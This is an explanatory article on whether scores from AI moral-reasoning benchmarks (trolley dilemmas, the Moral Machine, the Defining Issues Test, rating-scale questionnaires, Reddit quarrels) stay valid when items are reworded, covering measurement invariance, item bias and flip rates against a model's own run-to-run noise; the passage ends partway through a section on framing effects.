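# Validity of AI moral-reasoning benchmarks under changes in wording, format and modality

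## What moral-reasoning tests ask and how they are scored

Moral-reasoning benchmarks are sets of dilemmas or questionnaire statements that researchers give to an AI system so they can score its answers. The system is usually a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in writing. Researchers use the scores to describe which acts a model rates as acceptable, how closely its judgments match people's, and how well it reasons about right and wrong. Many of the tests come from psychology, where researchers used them for decades to study people. An item is a dilemma or statement together with the question about it, and a verdict is a model's answer to an item.

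A small edit to a test item can change a model's verdict. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 of these posts to four models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B). In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend suffers severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he tried to steer her away from it, and she felt judged. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him.

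The events in the story had stayed the same, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva wrote the edit as a persuasion cue that should have helped the narrator. A reader could fairly take a man's lack of self-doubt as evidence about how he had behaved, so the changed verdict is not clearly a mistake. It still casts doubt on an assumption that Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, find behind many benchmarks, that models have fairly stable moral preferences a test can measure. How much doubt it casts depends on the test, because the main kinds collect different answers and score them differently.

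### Sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, the respondent can save several people by harming one. The best-known examples are two trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die.

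Sacrificing one person saves five in both the switch and footbridge cases, yet people answer them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81 percent chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The worker's death in the switch case is a side effect, whereas the large man's death in the footbridge case is the means of saving the five, and pushing him takes personal force. The visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are poor estimates for whole countries. The difference in direction is more reliable, since people chose the sacrifice more often in the switch case in every country in the data.

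Researchers usually score accepting the sacrifice as utilitarian, because it saves more lives, and refusing it as deontological, because that respects a rule against killing. They treat the share of accepted sacrifices as a measure of how far the respondent puts outcomes before rules.

Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that that reading is unreliable because someone may accept a sacrifice out of concern for the five or out of indifference to harming the one. People high in psychopathy accept more sacrifices than others do, but they are unlikely to care more about the general welfare. Refusal is also ambiguous, because in the standard cases it means doing nothing, which some people prefer whatever is at stake.

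The remedy they review, known as CNI, presents each dilemma in four variants. The variants differ in whether acting does more good than harm and in whether a moral norm forbids the act or demands it. From the pattern of answers, researchers estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I), each as a number between 0 and 1. For the standard trolley arrangement, the probability of accepting the sacrifice is then

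C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

A respondent with C = 0.30, N = 0.20 and I = 0.50 accepts 58 percent of sacrifices. A respondent with C = 0.16, N = 0 and I = 0.50 also accepts 58 percent and so gets the same usual score, despite giving no weight to norms and about half as much weight to consequences.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online game that extends the sacrificial dilemma to many attributes at once. Each item shows two possible outcomes of an accident that a self-driving car cannot avoid, and the player clicks on the preferable one. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered 39.61 million of these decisions, varying nine attributes that included age, species, the number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

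They summarised the decisions by computing an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute. This is the difference the attribute makes to a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varies. A made-up version with two attributes and two respondents shows the arithmetic.

| Character | Spared by respondent A | Spared by respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Young, crossing legally | 80% | 80% |
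| Young, jaywalking | 60% | 20% |
| Old, crossing legally | 40% | 60% |
| Old, jaywalking | 20% | 40% |

Respondent A spares young characters 70 percent of the time on average and old ones 30 percent, so the AMCE of youth is 0.40. Crossing legally raises a character's survival rate from 40 to 60 percent, so its AMCE is 0.20. In the real human data, the AMCE of youth was 0.49, one of the strongest effects.

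For respondent B, the AMCE of youth is zero because young and old characters both survive half the time. But B's choices still depend on age, since youth raises the survival rate by 20 points among people who cross legally and lowers it by 20 points among jaywalkers. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an average near zero can conceal effects that cancel out in this way. Effects can also cancel out between respondents who disagree with one another.

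Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave dilemmas of this type to language models and measured how far each model's nine AMCEs were from the nine human ones. The measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same measure. A small distance means a close match with people, but the distance does not show which attributes a mismatch comes from. In the two-attribute example, a model with AMCEs of 0.10 for youth and 0.20 for legal crossing is 0.30 away from respondent A, and so is a model with 0.40 and 0.50, although the first gives age almost no weight and the second gives legal crossing a lot. Takemoto also excluded answers that did not clearly pick a side, so the distance describes a model only on the dilemmas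 where it gave a clear answer.

### The Defining Issues Test

Researchers base the main score of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) on the considerations behind a verdict, not on the verdict itself. The psychologist James Rest based the test on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops through six stages. At Stages 1 and 2 people think about punishment and their own interests, at Stage 3 about approval, and at Stage 4 about law and social order. At Stages 5 and 6, called post-conventional, they appeal to rights, fairness and universal principles, even when these conflict with existing law.

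The respondent reads a story, selects one of two courses of action or "can't decide", rates twelve statements for their importance to the decision, and then ranks the four most important. A few of the statements are deliberate nonsense, and an attentive respondent should rate them low.

Rest's own stories are not freely available, but *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) adds four more in the same form. In one of them, Timmy, a software engineer, discovers a bug that could expose customers' confidential data. Nobody else knows about the bug, and he needs at least four hours to fix it, but he is due to officiate at his best friend's wedding in two hours. Suppose a respondent ranks four of the twelve statements as follows. The stage labels are illustrative.

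| Rank | Consideration | Stage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protecting the rights and interests of customers | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | Upholding the rules of his profession and company | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | Acting on his conscience and on honesty | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | Pleasing his friend | 3 | 10 |

The post-conventional score, or P-score, is 60 out of 100, the combined points for Stages 5 and 6. Stage 4 gives a "maintaining norms" score of 30, and Stages 2 and 3 give a "personal interest" score of 10. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use the same pattern of stages in a worked example in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* If the respondent chose the same four statements but swapped the first- and fourth-ranked ones, the P-score would fall from 60 to 30. The respondent's answer on whether Timmy should go to the wedding does not affect the P-score.

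The P-score, averaged over several stories, is supposed to show how mature a respondent's moral reasoning is. Tanmay and colleagues cite surveys in which junior high-school students scored around 20, senior high-school students 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. Ranking the statements at random also gives a fairly high score, averaging 25 if three of a story's twelve statements are post-conventional and 33.33 if four are. Over the nine stories in their study, the random average is 30.56, about the level of the senior high-school students. The surveys did not use the same nine stories, so the comparison is rough, but a score near 30 could clearly come from guessing.

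Critics of Kohlberg also dispute the scale itself, arguing that his ordering of moral stages favours individualistic cultures and neglects intuition and emotion. Someone who accepts this criticism can agree that a respondent scored 60 but deny that a score of 60 reflects better reasoning than a score of 40.

### Questionnaires with rating scales

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on a theory by Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, who trace morality to innate intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In half the items of the widely used 30-item form, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, for example whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they rate their agreement with moral statements. All ratings are from 0 to 5, and each foundation's score is the average of its six items. Researchers read the five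 scores as a profile of the respondent's moral priorities. The questionnaire contains no stories, and its scores do not rank respondents by moral maturity or correctness.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale works in a similar way. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give away money one does not need, and four concern instrumental harm, such as accepting innocent deaths if more people survive overall. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to fifteen models and compared their average ratings with those of a human sample. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 nearly matched people on impartial beneficence (3.64 against 3.65) but scored much lower on instrumental harm (2.04 against 3.31).

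### Everyday conflicts

The remaining kind of test uses quarrels that people have reported, often taken from the forum where the tea story appeared. Its users choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information to say. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept all five for their models. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) uses 131 contested stories and asks only whether the narrator or the others are wrong, which excludes the verdict that most models first gave in the tea case.

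Researchers count how often a model gives each verdict, and sometimes how often it agrees with human judges. They take these counts to show how the model assigns blame in everyday conflicts, which provide more context than a trolley case. However, only one party to the quarrel tells each story, and the forum tends to clear that narrator. A model that sided with every narrator would therefore often agree with the forum without considering the details of any case.

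### What a score can support

Researchers use these scores to draw conclusions about which verdicts a model gives, how well it matches people, and how well it reasons.

The most modest claim is about a model's verdicts, such as that it accepted a sacrifice or blamed a narrator. This claim requires no theory of moral maturity, but the model's answers must be consistent enough to report.

Researchers who claim that a model matches people must also specify which people. The comparison group is often whoever was available, such as players of a viral online game, users of one forum or, for the Oxford scale, 282 mostly college-educated participants. A model can also match a group's average while differing greatly from it on single items, because errors in one direction can offset errors in the other.

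A claim about reasoning concerns how a respondent reaches a verdict. Khandelwal and colleagues call the resolution of a DIT story "moral judgment" and the ranked considerations "moral reasoning". Two people can both tell Timmy to fix the bug, one for the customers' sake and one because he might lose his job. The DIT can distinguish them because it records which considerations they rank highest, while a test that records only verdicts cannot. Using these rankings, Tanmay and colleagues gave GPT-4 a P-score of 55.68, which is in the range of graduate students. But DIT respondents pick considerations from a ready-made list, so a high score is better evidence that a model recognises principled considerations than that it would think of them unaided.

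### Validity, reliability and repeated runs

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raised an objection of this type to the Moral Machine. They argued that people's apparent wish for cars to value lives unequally came from the game's trolley-type design. Players spared the young far more often than the old, but the dispute is over whether those choices show what people want cars to do.

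Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. One check is to test people twice and correlate the scores. For CNI, Gawronski and Ng report one-month correlations of 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms, but only 0.41 for the preference for inaction. Another check, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely people's answers to related items vary together. It was also lowest for the preference for inaction, at 0.53 and 0.37 on the two occasions. High reliability does not establish validity. For example, someone who always chooses inaction would look perfectly deontological on trolley cases every month, even without caring about any moral rule. Reliability on one form of a test also does not show whether scores from a reworded or translated form have the same meaning, a condition that psychologists call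 measurement invariance.

Randomness in how language models produce answers is another source of unreliability. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. If a model's probabilities are 60 percent for "no one at fault" and 40 percent for "narrator at fault", a single run shows only one verdict, not how close the two probabilities were.

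Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by running every original post three times at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict between runs on 3.9 percent of posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 6.2 percent, Qwen2.5 72B on 9.8 percent and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4 percent. Each model judged each edited post only once, so a single changed verdict on the tea story could be chance, but three models are unlikely to have switched together by chance alone. The story was picked from thousands as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such an edit changes a verdict.

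For 200 posts they also drew fifteen answers per model and computed the normalised entropy, a measure of how widely the verdicts spread:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts (five here), and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. Fifteen identical verdicts give a score of 0, an even spread over all five gives 1, and a twelve-to-three split gives about 0.31. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, so most posts got the same verdict nearly every time, and the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of posts.

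Some researchers avoid sampling answers. For their two-option dilemmas, Shaw and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the two answers directly and divided the probability of the rule-following act by the sum of both. Others average the answers from repeated runs, and Marraffini and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. An average can mislead if the answers contradict one another. The model Falcon-40B averaged 4.27 on impartial beneficence, which looks like a mild opinion on the seven-point scale. But its standard deviation was 2.76, close to the largest the scale allows, which means most of its answers were near the two ends. Marraffini and colleagues discarded that score and four others of their thirty, using a cut-off they chose by eye from a histogram.

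## What makes scores from two versions comparable

Repeating a test in identical form shows how much its scores vary by chance. Researchers who reword a dilemma, translate it or turn it into a picture also need to know whether a score of 40 on the new version means the same as a score of 40 on the old one.

Every moral test has a construct, the property its makers want to measure, such as maturity of moral reasoning or willingness to accept harm for a greater good. Two versions are fully comparable if, once a respondent's level of the construct is known, learning which version they took would not improve a prediction of their answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against using human tests on AI systems, state this condition in a form that Meredith published in 1993:

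F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the respondent's level of the construct, g for the respondent's group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. For a reworded test, g is the version, so respondents at level y must have the same chance of giving any particular pattern of answers whichever version they take. This condition is strict, and many claims need only a weaker one.

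### Five things that can stay the same

Calling a new version "the same dilemma" can mean that it has the same text, meaning, morally relevant facts or difficulty, or that it measures the same construct. A version can keep some of these and lose others, as in the story of Timmy, an engineer who must choose between fixing a dangerous software bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding.

| Change to Timmy's story | Text | Meaning | Relevant facts | Difficulty | Construct |
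|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He needs at least four hours" becomes "The repair will take four hours or more" | changed | same | same | probably same | probably same |
| The company is in Leeds instead of Boston | changed | changed | same | probably same | probably same |
| Technical jargon describes the bug | changed | same | same | changed | doubtful |
| The respondent ranks what most people would find important | changed in the instructions | changed | same | not comparable | changed |
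| A nurse finds a faulty drug pump before her sister's wedding | changed | changed | changed | possibly same | possibly same |

In a test without right answers, an item's difficulty is how high a respondent must be on the construct to give the answer that counts towards it. On the Defining Issues Test, ranking the customers' rights first counts towards the post-conventional score. Jargon in the description makes that ranking harder to reach, because a respondent who cannot follow the description will not see that customers are in danger. The item then also measures technical vocabulary. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on biased items in biology tests, gives a similar example in which students must know the phrase "diabetic nephropathy" to answer a question about how the body keeps itself in balance.

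Keeping the text unchanged does not guarantee that scores measure the same construct either. If a model's training data included Timmy's story and its scoring, the model could rank the statements from memory, and the score would measure recall.

A careful reader can check whether two versions have the same text and meaning. Deciding whether they have the same relevant facts also requires a judgment about which facts matter morally. For their study of Reddit quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 edited posts. Both judged that every post kept its core conflict, and 94 percent passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the facts. But whether two versions are equally difficult and measure the same construct depends on how respondents answer, so a reader cannot establish either by inspecting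 the text.

The nurse's story could be the better substitute for Timmy's, even though the two share no facts. Psychologists often write parallel forms, two sets of items that differ in content but measure the same thing, so that they can test people twice without repeating a question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies this idea to language models by treating prompts with equivalent meaning as parallel forms. If scores differ between such prompts, the test is unreliable in that respect, even if each prompt gives steady results when repeated.

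### The measurement model

Psychologists have a standard model of how a construct leads to an answer:

observed answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

Sühr and colleagues model the answer to item i as Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the respondent's level of the construct. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when that level is zero, which researchers usually set as the average. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. It equals the covariance of the answer and the construct divided by the variance of the construct. The error εᵢ covers everything else, including a model's random variation between runs.

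Suppose a statement about accepting innocent deaths has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. A respondent half a unit above average has an expected rating of 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4. If that respondent gives a 4, the error is 0.6.

A straight line suits ratings better than verdicts, since the probability of choosing "permissible" cannot go below 0 or above 1. For two-option items, researchers therefore apply an intercept and a slope to the logarithm of the odds. *Checking Equity* describes this method with the total score as a proxy for the construct. Ratings on a scale with few steps also need thresholds, the points on an underlying continuous scale at which a respondent moves from one rating to the next, such as from 3 to 4. Relabeling the rating scale could move the thresholds even if the wording of the dilemma stays the same.

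The equation assumes that each answer reflects one construct. Gawronski and Ng warn that respondents may accept the sacrifice in the standard trolley cases for opposite reasons, which would violate that assumption. No single value of ξ would then describe all the respondents, and matching two versions on their average scores would not fix the problem.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually test Meredith's condition in steps, each of which allows more comparisons than the one before.

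Configural invariance requires the same number of constructs in both versions, with the same items belonging to each. If respondents to a picture version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire answered the care and fairness items as if they were one topic, the original version's separate care score would have no counterpart in the picture version. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out any comparison of scale scores in such a case. If configural invariance holds, researchers can discuss the same constructs in both versions, but they cannot yet compare the scores.

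Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit change in the construct changes the answers by the same amount in both versions. Researchers can then compare correlations, for example whether care scores correlate as strongly with charitable giving in the picture version as in the written one. They can also compare differences between respondents on one version with differences on the other.

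Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts and permits comparisons of averages. Without it, one set of scores can be uniformly too high or too low, as *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* points out. For ratings, Lin requires equal thresholds rather than equal intercepts, and applies this standard to any comparison of average scores between people and models.

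A made-up scale shows why the intercepts matter. It has four statements about harming some people to save others, rated from 1 to 7, and each has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. The score is the average of the four ratings. Respondent P is half a unit above average on the construct, and respondent Q is half a unit below. A researcher then replaces "sacrifice one person" with "kill one person" in one statement. The act and its result are the same, but "kill" is harsher, and everyone's expected rating of that statement falls by one point. The last column of the table shows a different change: the statement becomes so confusing that its loading drops to zero, while its intercept stays at 3.

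| | Original | One intercept falls by 1 | One loading falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score of P | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.30 |
| Expected score of Q | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Neither respondent's willingness to accept harm has changed, but someone who compared P's 3.15 with scores on the original would place P at 0.19 on the construct instead of 0.5. The moved intercept doesn't affect the difference between P and Q, so a researcher who gave both of them the "kill" version could still compare them. With the confusing statement, the difference between them would also be wrong.

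Real data often fail these tests. In *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020) tested five statements that describe good and evil as real forces. A fit index with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.992 to 0.947 when they forced the loadings to be equal across groups, and to 0.810 when they forced both the loadings and the intercepts to be equal. By the convention they followed, a fall of more than 0.01 is substantial. A test that tolerates small differences gave a more favourable result.

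Statisticians also disagree about how much should depend on such tests. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, reject the common view that groups must pass them before researchers can compare averages. The "kill" statement suggests why someone might agree. One researcher could treat its lower rating as an artefact of wording and adjust for it, while another could leave the score alone on the view that reluctance to endorse killing, plainly named, is part of what the scale ought to measure. Statistics can identify which intercept moved, but choosing between these two treatments requires a decision about the construct. Passing the tests also doesn't make a score valid, since two versions can measure the wrong thing in the same way.

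Loadings are hard to estimate for language models. Researchers need respondents at different levels of the construct, and the differences between a hundred runs of a single model are mostly error, so they need many models. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500, but many of these descend from a few pre-trained models and so amount to far fewer than 4,500 independent respondents. Lin therefore considers invariance inapplicable to a study of one model. He advises that researchers comparing several models or sets of prompts may have to establish invariance before treating a difference in scores as a difference in the construct.

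Models have an advantage over people as test subjects because a researcher can give a model each version of a dilemma in a fresh conversation, whereas a person answering the second version may remember the first. If the model's answers differ by more than chance, the change in version must be the cause, because the model was the same both times.

### Items that shift in opposite directions

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents at the same level of the construct answer it differently depending on their group or the version. In *uniform* DIF, one version draws higher answers at every level of the construct, as the original statement did compared with the version that used the word "kill". In *non-uniform* DIF, the slope changes, so the size or direction of the gap depends on the level.

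Shifts in individual items can cancel out in the total. Suppose the researcher who wrote "kill" into one statement also added "to prevent a catastrophe" to another, and that this raised everyone's expected rating of it by one point. P's expected ratings are now 2.4, 4.4, 3.4 and 3.4. The average is still 3.40, as it was before the two changes, although half the statements function differently. A colleague who later shortened the scale by dropping the catastrophe statement would find P's score at 3.07 and might attribute the drop to the wrong cause.

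*Checking Equity* demonstrates such masking with a simulated 20-item test for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Both groups have the same distribution of total scores, with a mean of 11.60, yet two items function differently for men and women. The tutorial's other example is a real physiology test, on which men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92. None of three statistical methods found an item with DIF, so the tutorial attributes the gap to a difference in understanding. With 246 men and 405 women, the methods could have missed small shifts, but the two examples show that comparing total scores is not enough to determine whether items work the same way for both groups.

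Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson describe the opposite risk in *DIF Amplification and Cancellation*. Several items that share material can each shift too little to detect, but the shifts add up. Moral tests are exposed to this risk because they often ask many questions about one story. On the Defining Issues Test, rewording one story could slightly affect the ratings of all twelve statements that follow it.

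An item can show DIF and still be fair. On a Czech entrance test for medical school, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Reviewers attributed this to the time that women there spend with children, and the faculty kept the question because doctors need the knowledge. Moral tests require similar judgments. If adding a photograph of the victim makes respondents less willing to accept a sacrifice, the item may now also be measuring sympathy. That is a reason to remove the photograph if the researcher wants to measure how much weight respondents give to the number of lives, but not if the researcher counts sympathy as part of moral judgment.

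### Tests without an answer key

If a model solves an arithmetic problem but fails a reworded copy, it has lost accuracy, because the correct answer is the same for both. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe that correctness is undefined in moral judgment, so researchers cannot dismiss a changed verdict as an error, and it might even be better than the original.

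A changed verdict counts against a model only if the altered feature is morally irrelevant, and that irrelevance needs an argument. The argument is easy to make for answer labels. Lin cites work in which moral judgments changed when researchers replaced "Case 1" with "(A)", and no moral theory gives weight to a label. Irrelevance is much harder to argue for in the two trolley cases. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count will see diverting a trolley and pushing a man as the same choice, and will call it inconsistent to accept the first and refuse the second. But someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means will expect a good judge to answer that way.

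Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly divide their edits into two kinds. Some preserve the dilemma, such as changing the weather or retelling the story in the third person, and they think it reasonable to expect the same verdict after these. Others add something to the dilemma, such as the narrator's remark that he has reacted this way before. If a model blames him more after that remark, the changed verdict alone cannot show whether the model responded sensibly to evidence or was swayed by rhetoric.

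Scores may not be comparable when a story is retold in the third person. Readers have reason to discount a first-person account of a quarrel, since the narrator has a stake in the outcome. An outside narrator sounds neutral, so the same claims may deserve more trust. The retelling would then change the evidence about what happened, even though it keeps every event. Before calling a changed verdict an error, researchers would have to rule this out, for example by telling the model that the same person wrote both accounts.

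Researchers can estimate a minimum error rate without an answer key if they can show that the differences between two versions of an item don't affect which verdict is right. If each item has exactly one right verdict, a model that gives different verdicts on the two versions must be wrong at least once. A flip rate of 20 percent therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10 percent across the two versions. The calculation does not identify which verdicts are wrong, and it fails for items on which two verdicts are equally defensible.

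### Same verdicts, same average or same ranking

Researchers who report that a result "held up" under rewording may mean that each item got the same verdict, that the average score stayed the same, or that the models ranked in the same order. In the invented results below, three models answer 100 sacrificial dilemmas in two wordings.

| Model | Sacrifices accepted, original | Sacrifices accepted, reworded | Verdicts changed |
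|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Model A has the same average in both wordings because ten of its verdicts changed in each direction. Models B and C each changed only ten verdicts, all from accepting a sacrifice to rejecting it, so their averages fell. The three models rank in the same order in both wordings. Identical verdicts would guarantee identical averages and rankings, but a stable ranking is only weak evidence that the averages are stable and no evidence that particular verdicts are.

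What must stay the same between two versions depends on the claim the scores are used to support. If the claim is that a model blames the narrator of a certain story, the model's verdict on that story must be stable. If the claim is about how closely a model matches people on average, as with the distance that researchers compute from Moral Machine data, the averages must be stable. For a leaderboard, only the order of the models must be stable.

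In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, averages were steadier than individual verdicts. Small surface edits to the Reddit posts changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, but about equally in both directions, so the overall distribution of blame hardly moved. How many verdicts count as changed also depends on how finely researchers divide them. If they score only whether the narrator is to blame, a move from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" no longer counts as a change. Across all the edits to the posts, 72 percent of GPT-4.1's verdict changes did not alter whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 22 percent of Qwen2.5 72B's.

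The best evidence for stable rankings comes from image recognition. Sühr and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models' accuracy differed considerably between the old and new sets, but the models ranked in the same order. Later work found cases where performance on the original and recreated sets was unrelated or inversely related. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial language models are trained on different data, and moral verdicts have no accuracy by which to rank models, so the 2019 result is weak support for moral leaderboards.

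In the measurement model, a shift in the intercept doesn't change the ranking if the shift is the same for every language model. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view of the posts, GPT-4.1 changed 17.2 percent of its verdicts and Qwen2.5 72B changed 30.2 percent. These rates don't show which way the average scores moved, but the difference between them makes an equal shift unlikely. If the shifts differ, models with nearly equal scores could swap ranks after a small edit.

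### Comparing flips with self-disagreement

A flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between two versions. Some of those verdicts would have changed without any edit, because models choose their words partly at random. Researchers can estimate how many by running the identical version again and measuring self-disagreement, the share of items whose verdict changes between the two runs. If a model changes 8 percent of its verdicts after a rewording and 8 percent on an identical rerun, the flip rate is no evidence that the rewording had any effect.

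Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report both figures. Their surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Their point-of-view edits retold the post in the first or third person without the forum's phrasing.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Self-disagreement over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
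| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |

They conclude that the effects of surface edits stay largely within the models' own noise and that the effects of viewpoint changes clearly exceed it. The conclusion about viewpoint is secure for all four models, but the one about surface edits is doubtful for GPT-4.1, whose surface flip rate is nearly twice its self-disagreement rate.

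The comparison is also too lenient, because the two columns measure different things. Self-disagreement is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives one verdict on a post with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs will disagree with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27, but a fourth run will differ from their majority with a probability of only about 0.12.

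With two possible verdicts, the second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first. Applying this to the table gives an expected chance flip rate of 1.3 to 2.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 to 8.9 percent for DeepSeek V3. Only DeepSeek V3's surface flip rate falls within its expected range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is well above its range, and Qwen2.5 72B's is slightly above. The correction is rough because the models chose among five verdicts, not two, but it suggests that even trivial edits changed some verdicts.

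An edit can change a model's usual verdict even when the flip rate is close to the model's self-disagreement. Suppose a model blames the narrator of a post with probability 0.6, and an edit lowers this to 0.4. Two runs of the original disagree 48 percent of the time, and one run of each version disagrees 52 percent of the time. A researcher who ran each version only once could easily miss the reversal, so detecting it requires repeated runs of both versions.

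Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, hides the problem. Self-disagreement falls to about zero, and every flip then looks like an effect of the edit. But an edit that moves a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict, just as one that moves it from 0.95 to 0.05 does. Verdicts nearer a tie are also more likely to flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used normalised entropy to measure how widely repeated verdicts spread, and estimated the chance that an edit would flip a verdict at 15 to 25 percent for posts with an entropy of about 0.05, depending on the model, and 35 to 55 percent for posts with an entropy of 0.4.

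## Rewording the dilemma

People also change their moral answers when researchers reword a dilemma. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, asked participants to choose which of two groups would die. Half the participants read about the people each option would kill, and half about the people it would save. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly affected the choices. The order of the dilemmas changed the answers to one series but made no major difference to two others. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists five later papers that report order effects. Researchers can avoid order effects in language models by giving each dilemma in a fresh conversation, but they still have to choose a wording for it.

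The best-known wording effect comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Among participants who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain programme, compared with 22 percent of those who read that 400 people would die under it.

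*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type with 49,564 participants. Where each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was d = 0.50, a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' averages. On a two-option question, that is roughly the difference between 39 and 61 percent. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and adding 93 estimated missing results lowered the effect to 0.22, or roughly 45 percent against 55. By the same conversion, the original disease result is about 1.2, much larger than the usual effect of rewording on people.

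*It's not right but it's permitted* cites evidence that a highly emotional tone slightly changes how wrong an act seems. Expertise does not appear to protect people from framing effects, so a model whose answers change with framing shares a weakness with trained philosophers. In the experiments behind *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist*, framing and order effects were no weaker among participants who knew the trolley problem or claimed expertise on the issues. Making participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either.

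### Which edits leave the moral facts alone

Some critics of framing research argue that the two wordings don't always give the same information. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. McDonald and colleagues accept that researchers would have to settle this objection case by case.

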